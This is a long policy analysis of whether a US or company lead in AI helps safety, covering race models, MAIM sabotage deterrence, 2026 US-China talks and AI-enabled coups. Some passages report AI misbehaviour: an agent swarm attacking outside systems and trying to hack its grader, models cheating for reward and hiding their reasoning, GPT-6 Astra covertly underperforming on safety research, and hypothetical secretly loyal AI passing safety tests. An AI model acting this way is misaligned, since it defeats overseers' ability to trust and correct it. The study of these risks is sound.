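The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the United States did not use its bombs to stop either. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back because they thought the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and because they didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

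The lead also gave the United States less of a military advantage than it seemed to. The country had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and a 1949 military study concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender. The United States had the technology well before it had the means to win a war with it, and by the time its arsenal was large enough to achieve more, the monopoly was nearly over.

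American intelligence also misjudged the length of the lead. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was 1953. Estimates of the American lead in AI have also been too long. In late 2022, some experts put American AI three years or more ahead of China's, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), but Chinese developers overtook GPT-4 little more than a year after its release. A leader deciding whether to use its advantage before it ends might misjudge how much time it has.

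An AI lead would differ from the nuclear monopoly in several ways. Nuclear bombs did not help to design better bombs or build more factories, but advanced AI might help to design better AI and build more factories, so a four-year lead could be worth far more. An AI leader might also have options short of mass killing, such as disabling an army's computers, and public opinion would restrain their use less. On the other hand, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, whereas any serious AI rival today has them or has an ally that does. The monopoly is good evidence that leaders may decline to use an advantage, but weaker evidence about what an AI advantage could achieve if they used it.

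### Catching up, stealing and striking first

The Soviet Union responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme. Kokotajlo noted that it still needed four more years to build a bomb, even though it already had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner expected China to respond similarly once its leaders took superintelligence seriously. He pointed out that China had built about as much new electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total, and that it could combine that capacity with stolen algorithms. Chips remain China's weak point, since Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

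A country that doubts it can catch up in AI can instead strengthen its nuclear deterrent by building more silos, submarines and launchers, or by keeping them on higher alert. Pimpale expects countries to start doing this as soon as they believe an AI leader might one day be able to disarm them, well before it can. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to survive, but they worry about what countries would do to preserve it. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears an attack on its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire. AI adds another danger if commanders rely on it to warn them of an attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

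Followers could also form an alliance. Kokotajlo thought that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than a trade coalition, because AI progress depends more on a few exceptional people talking face to face and less on the separate actions of millions. An alliance would be harder still for China because the key chipmaking countries, the Netherlands and Taiwan, have closer ties to the United States.

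If none of this seems likely to work, a follower might attack the leader's AI programme before the lead becomes too large. Pimpale lists poisoning training data, disrupting supply chains and sabotaging training runs as options, and warns that attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. The follower would have to act early, because destroying a data centre doesn't remove a model that the leader has already trained and copied elsewhere. It would therefore have to decide whether to attack before it knows much about how dangerous the leader's AI will be.

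### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed using this threat as a deterrent. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every country expects this, none would try.

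The proposal describes a ladder of responses in which a rival would start with spying, then covertly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this already described the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are large, hard to hide and easy to damage. They wanted governments to make the situation more stable by agreeing on the steps of the ladder, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

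Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, pointed out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a country may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence. They also doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, slowed Iran's nuclear programme for a time but did not end it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that bombing another nuclear power's data centres could start a great-power war, so a rival may not believe the threat.

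The critics have some historical support. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, though China could not then have struck back with nuclear weapons. But sabotage doesn't have to be certain to deter a leader, which might prefer to negotiate if it thought its most expensive training run had even a moderate chance of failing. Ordinary commercial progress and a bid for dominance also look much the same from outside, so a country that waits for clear proof may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion could attack a company that was only building a better product. The proposal needs inspections to work well, and governments that could agree on inspections might also be able to agree on limits.

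### Why racing for dominance may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China believed that an American victory would leave it defenceless, it would have every reason to attack before the United States finished. The paper also argues that a race would increase the chance that people lose control of the AI, and that victory would concentrate so much power that it could undermine democracy in the winning country.

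They described the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Suppose a country rates mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. It does better by holding back if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If it rated racing alone at 5 instead of 3, it would always do better by racing.

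The size of the lead affects which of these games the two sides are playing. A country a few months ahead would have to race through dangerous work with a rival close behind, so it might well rate racing alone at 3. A country three years ahead might think it could finish safely before anyone could respond, and rate it at 5. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most convincing for leads about as long as today's. It also depends on the assumption that rivals would respond forcefully. If China's leaders doubted that superintelligence would be decisive, they would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race.

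### What the talks of 2026 produced

The American and Chinese governments have made a little progress towards such trust. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that night the White House announced in a fact sheet that the countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both measures the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

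Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account, saying both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This pledge is broader than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

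None of the announced measures limits how capable either country's AI may become, or lets one side check what the other is doing. The incident channel may still be useful, because a government that suspected sabotage after a training run failed or a power station shut down could ask the other government about it before retaliating.

The competition also continued. The American government tightened its restrictions on chips and foreign data centres three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with the competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the chip restrictions would test the improved relations. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

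### Does a large lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic argued in *2028* that a large lead would give the United States and its allies leverage to bring China into cooperation on AI safety. Aschenbrenner went further, arguing that democracies should get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else. He considered a treaty between close rivals unrealistic because each would fear that the other might abandon it and reach superintelligence first. His precedent was the United States' offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

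The history of nuclear arms control only partly supports this view. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed to place nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. In 1963 the two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests, in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1972 to limit their own missiles. By then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. The 1968 treaty shows that powerful countries can bargain successfully with those that lack a technology. But the United States led that effort together with the Soviet Union, which it had not first defeated or outpaced.

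Pimpale explains why a large lead might hinder an arms-control agreement. Arms-control treaties have worked when both sides gave something up, and a leader has little reason to sign one from which only the follower gains. The follower also has reason to doubt an agreement, since a leader that keeps improving its AI could break it later from an even stronger position. The positions taken in Shenzhen fit this account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, whose country leads, opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi, whose country is behind, called for coordination. This is a single case, and Trump may have opposed such rules even without a lead.

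Chips give the United States more practical leverage than the threat of dominance does. The United States could offer to relax export controls in return for inspections or limits on training, and reimpose the controls if China cheated. China would immediately gain something it wants, without having to trust American intentions years ahead. But the United States would give up part of its lead, so those who value the lead most would be the least willing to make the offer.

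Kokotajlo, whose 2019 essay imagined leading companies going silent, has since moved towards openness. He and several co-authors have published *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that each could see whether the other was preparing to pull ahead. A leader that agreed to this would reduce its rivals' fear of a surprise, but it would also show them much of what had put it ahead.

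## Would a lead make AI development safer?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the time for safety work and that work succeeds. The United States is six to nine months ahead of China, but the top American companies are at most a few months apart. If one of them slowed down alone, its American competitors would overtake it before it could use the full lead over China.

### The case for having time in hand

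Before releasing a powerful model, a developer can test it for dangerous behaviour, retrain it or improve its safeguards, all of which takes time. A developer a year ahead of everyone else could stop for six months to do this work and still be ahead, while one with a month's lead could not.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, built a set of plans on this idea in 2025. In these plans, how much safety work a developer can do depends on its lead time and on political will. Political will matters as much as lead time because a company or government may prefer to use a lead to get further ahead.

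In its paper *2028*, Anthropic applied the argument to China. It argued that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It added that Chinese developers take less care. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

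These figures are evidence that a Chinese lead could be dangerous. They are weaker evidence that a close race makes developers careless, because the American companies whose models did better were in a close race with one another.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead over China of about that length. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous AI. Today's models can do both, and he considers them a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked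 computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading its work.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much care a leader would take. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

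The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake if:

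s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.6 cuts that chance to 40%, and a lead of 1 removes it. Reducing enmity to 0.5 also helps, because a leader with a lead of 0.2 then chooses a safety level of 0.4.

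In this model, a lead is a gap in capability rather than time, and its value depends on how much precautions slow a team down. If safety work took almost no time, even a small lead would be enough to offset the delay.

### More rivals and more information

The next table shows the chance of disaster in races where µ is 2, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

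| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous in this model, partly because they shrink the lead. The best team is ahead of the second by an average of 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

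Information makes the race more dangerous because most leads are small. In the first row of the table, teams that know nothing take full precautions, since cutting precautions would only slightly improve their chances of winning. When teams know everything, the leader takes full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other races, it knows that a rival is close and cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

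*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends this model to examine whether companies could make the race safer by promising in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. It also gives a formula for each team's expected payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, each team's expected payoff is 0.29 from the race, but 0.5 if both are bound to take full precautions. Both would therefore gain from an agreement made early. A team that already knows it is far behind has less to gain, because it would almost certainly lose to a rival it regards as an enemy.

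### How much safety could a delay buy?

The 2013 model does not include time, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of a lead of six months or two years. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds time by modelling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, danger rises with capability and with the speed of progress, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system. At the assumed rate, a year of safety research cuts the later danger by almost two-thirds.

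A developer that slows down reaches each dangerous level with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer there. In Gan's main example, the benefit is much larger than the cost:

| Length of the period | Delay compared with racing | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | None | 75% |
| 28 months | 10 months | 53% |
| 30 months | 12 months | 47% |
| 55 months | 37 months | 12% |
| 69 months | 51 months | 6% |

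The starting figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real risk. How the risk falls with longer delays is more useful than its absolute level. A delay of ten months, slightly longer than the American lead over China, removes less than a third of the risk. By Gan's formulas, a delay of about 19 months removes more than half, and one of 37 months removes more than four-fifths.

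All the companies in this table slow down together. A single leader that used up its lead would face the same danger from its own models, plus more danger from competitors still going at full speed.

The benefit also depends entirely on safety research making progress. In Gan's model, if the rate of learning is zero, delay only lengthens the exposure to danger, and no company has a safety reason to slow down.

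### Would the leader use the time?

In Gan's main example, three racing companies finish in 18 months, although they would be better off as a group if they took 69. Each company gets the full benefit of finishing early but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Each also hopes to take a commercial prize from the other two. The chance of disaster is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five.

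The pressure to hurry falls only slowly as a lead grows. Gan's formula for the prize implies that a company level with two rivals can raise the expected value of its business by 2.5% for each month it saves, provided there is no disaster. The gain is still 2.1% with a one-year lead, then falls to 1.3% with a two-year lead and 0.6% with a three-year lead. In the 2013 model, a leader has no reason to go faster once nobody can profitably overtake it. A longer lead remains valuable in Gan's model because arriving first improves a company's chances without guaranteeing the prize. Gan's model is closer to today's market, where customers can switch to whichever AI model is best.

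In Gan's model, the race is safest when nobody can get ahead. If every company published every discovery immediately, none would gain from speed, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real companies publish late and keep secrets, and foreign competitors would read the discoveries too. But the result fits the earlier model in one respect, because in both, races are most dangerous when a small effort can change who is in front.

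A leader may also not know how much time it has. OpenAI and Anthropic both have private models stronger than their public ones, so neither can measure its lead over the other from published scores. A leader that thinks it is between two and eight months ahead can safely count on only two months.

Followers may respond to a lead by becoming less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind tended more strongly to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. Such an experiment is weak evidence of how a large company or a government would behave, but it suggests a risk that the 2013 model leaves out, because in that model only the winner can cause a disaster. If a follower's AI can also cause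 one, the leader would have to not only be careful itself but also share its safety methods or use its time to build defences against other people's AI.

### Does seeking a lead speed everyone up?

Anthropic's strategy depends partly on being ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. The leading company has the most influence of this kind, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

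Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. He also pointed out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

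Whether a lead is worth pursuing depends on how much time it gains for safety research and how much the resulting competition takes away. Suppose a company gets six months ahead, but the competition this causes brings dangerous AI forward by a year. The company can spend its six months on safety, but everyone has a year less to do the same research.

A national race could have the same effect. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz noted that a US congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. As of early 2025, however, the evidence suggested that China's leaders were mainly interested in particular uses of AI, so an American programme might have prompted China to enter a race it had not yet joined. Chinese companies have since stayed close to the frontier, which makes the warning less relevant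 to commercial competition. It still applies to a government project that openly sought dominance, since China could respond with its own.

### One project or several?

A government could end the race between its own companies by merging them into one project. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge, since fewer teams usually meant less danger in their model. If any developer's failure would be a disaster for everyone, two developers with independent 10% chances of failure create a 19% chance of disaster. They would be as safe as a single developer with a 10% risk only if each cut its own risk to about 5%.

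Competition might make AI development safer because companies can learn from one another's accidents. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. A single secret project might conceal such an incident or fail to recognise it. If the project held a mistaken belief about safety, the mistake would also affect every model it built, and no other developer would be trying a different method.

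The Race to the Top also depends on having more than one company, because staff cannot choose the safer employer if there is only one. Outside inspectors could replace some of these checks. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and the same arrangement could be a condition of any merger. Inspectors would do less to reduce the separate risk that the people in charge of the only project might misuse its power.

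### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Under both models, one would expect this of a company whose rivals are only weeks or months behind. Anthropic would have borne all the disadvantages of a pause while its competitors carried on.

Critics saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic had put competition ahead of caution. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including some who want AI to advance faster, so the signatures do not show agreement on a remedy.

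Doubts had also grown inside the companies. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the strongest unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and many employees thought them unsafe to release. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

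OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if this hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports that last point, since the OpenAI models responsible had not been released. A company that withholds a model but uses it to speed up research may reach the next dangerous model sooner.

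According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

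The six-week training delay probably did little to slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. The delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

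These estimates are uncertain and measure only the effect on the pace of progress. Six weeks of security work could still prevent a theft. The episode shows that a company roughly level with its closest rival will sometimes accept a short delay, but not that it would accept one long enough to lose its position.

Both companies now favour limits that would apply to everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This fits Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down. In a related 2023 model, Jensen and colleagues examined whether governments could change companies' choices through the price of compute and subsidies for safety work.

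The main agreement so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not limit the speed of AI development. Five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan calculated that requiring every company to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25% would lower the chance of disaster from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster.

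A common speed limit would also favour whichever company was ahead when it began, because followers would have less chance to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. This is a reason to give the decision to a public body rather than to reject limits. Officials would often have to make disputed judgements, but Lifland would still let governments block dangerous training and releases, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest.

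### Could safety research use the time?

Amodei and Lifland both want to slow AI development, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he would pause as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China refused, his fallback would rely on the lead. The United States would continue as slowly as it could without losing it, while trying to slow China down.

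The people who spoke to Mills said researchers do not yet know how to control the most advanced models. Training that rewards success teaches models to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. Some of the strongest internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people checking them. If these problems worsen faster than detection tools improve, a developer could spend its whole lead testing a model and still not know whether it was safe.

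A leader might hope to get more out of a short lead by giving much of the safety research to AI. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported a problem with this plan. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. The model did not say it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

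OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and said an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The finding may therefore not apply to all safety research. If it did, and output fell by the same proportion, six months of AI safety work would produce less than four months' worth of results. The leader would also have to use part of its lead to check the work, and people would have to do much of that checking at human speed.

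## Who would hold control inside the leading country or company?

Executives at a few companies now decide how people may use the best AI models, and each company has competitors only weeks or months behind. If one company got far ahead, or a government merged the companies into a single project, competition would no longer restrain whoever was in charge. Boards, courts and elected officials would have to restrain them instead. These institutions are often slow, and they depend on employees, soldiers and civil servants being able to refuse orders. That protection weakens as AI takes over those people's work.

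### Three kinds of leader

| Who leads | Who decides what the AI is used for | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A country with several closely matched companies | Each company's executives, within the law | Competitors, customers, staff, courts and the government |
| One company far ahead of all others | That company's executives | Its board, its staff, courts and the government |
| A government with a single project | The head of government and a few officials | The legislature, courts and voters, if they know enough |

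The United States currently has several competing frontier AI companies. A customer whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI or Google, and each company has the expertise and the motive to expose another's misconduct. The choice also helps people with harmful plans, who need only one careless supplier.

A company far ahead of its competitors could choose which countries, industries or political campaigns got its best model. The government could still regulate the company, but officials might have to ask it what its AI could do, and might rely on that AI in their own work.

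In a government project, secrecy could keep most of the legislature from knowing what the AI was for. Few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project while they were funding it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

### How a small group could seize power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. When a group of Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy, and let a very small group or a single person take control.

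A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only that person, so that nobody was left to refuse orders. The leaders of an AI company could train a system to be secretly loyal to them. It would pass its safety tests and behave normally until it was running military robots or government computers. If it helped to build the next generation of AI, it could give those systems the same loyalty. A few executives or officials could also keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step.

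Armies have not yet handed their fighting to AI and may be slow to do so. AI soldiers might be harder to misuse than human ones if developers trained them to refuse unlawful orders and no single person could change that training. But someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful, and researchers cannot reliably show that a model has no hidden loyalty. People plotting a coup could not rule out a hidden loyalty in their own AI either. They would depend on it completely and have few people left to check it, so the coup could end with the AI in control.

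### What a long lead would change

A long lead makes exclusive access more dangerous. While several companies have similar capabilities, a plotter with a private model has to expect that a competitor's model could detect any hacking or help the government respond. A company two years ahead would have no such competitor, and would not need to sell its best model to keep its customers. The danger comes from the capability gap, so a lead of a few months could be enough if progress were very fast.

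How far AI replaces soldiers and officials depends mainly on how much work a government automates. A president could replace them with AI that was well behind the frontier, and so could a foreign government that had bought the system. Shortening the lead of the top country or company would do little to prevent this.

An executive can make an AI system secretly loyal to them whether or not their company is ahead. A long lead makes that loyalty harder to find, because fewer outsiders have AI good enough to inspect the system. The loyalty could also do more harm if every ministry and army bought from the same supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommended that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also wanted developers to check their models for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse by their own staff.

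A country's lead in frontier AI does not give anyone inside it exclusive access to the technology, as long as its companies compete. The lead would matter after a coup, though, because foreign governments would find it harder to pressure a regime whose AI they could not match.

### Should Western countries have a single project?

There is a serious case for merging Western developers. A merger would end the race between American companies and move decisions from company founders to officials who answer to voters.

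A single project that pooled American developers' compute could also lengthen the lead over China. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone. By the formula for compute ratios, pooling it would add about four months to the lead if effective compute grows 50-fold a year. The project could spend those months on safety.

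In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compared one project with several and doubted that the lead would grow this much. China might respond by merging its own developers, and it could gain more from doing so because its chips are spread over dozens of companies. By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of China's compute could gain up to seven months from such a merger. China might also increase its spying or blockade Taiwan, and an American government project might be slower and less inventive than competing companies. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down.

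The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson thought a single project was more likely to keep dangerous models from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal. The government could instead require strict security at several companies, or provide that security itself.

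Merging AI companies into a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would be left to expose abuses, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could, so the government and the project would be less able to check each other. A secret loyalty in the AI would be easier to hide because fewer independent experts could look for it.

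Good design could reduce these dangers. The project could be limited to the first stage of training and safety tests, then give private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and compete to sell. The law could also forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. But a government that wrote such rules could suspend them, whereas a company that faces competition loses customers if it stops serving them well.

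Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stressed their uncertainty and thought that how well a project was run mattered more than the number of projects. They also put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and doubts that governments can regulate a race between companies, has good reason to prefer a merger. Another argument for waiting is that a government could merge several companies later, but would find it much harder to break up a single project that had become very powerful.

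Two developers can split the market and both make money if the revenue from a frontier model is more than twice the cost of training it, so the rising cost of AI does not make a merger inevitable. A government could also limit how far one company gets ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggested requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Those models would be about seven months behind if effective compute grew 50-fold a year, and about four months behind if it grew 1,000-fold, so the permitted lead would shrink as progress sped up. The main drawback is that thieves would have more copies to steal.

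### Anthropic's founders and its trust

If companies stay separate, control of the leading one depends largely on who can overrule its executives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes this power as divided between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trust is supposed to hold the directors to that purpose, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

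| Holder | Voting power | Share of profits from this class of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

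Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to use their share, so any four of them can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Until then, the founders keep control even if they give away almost all their other shares.

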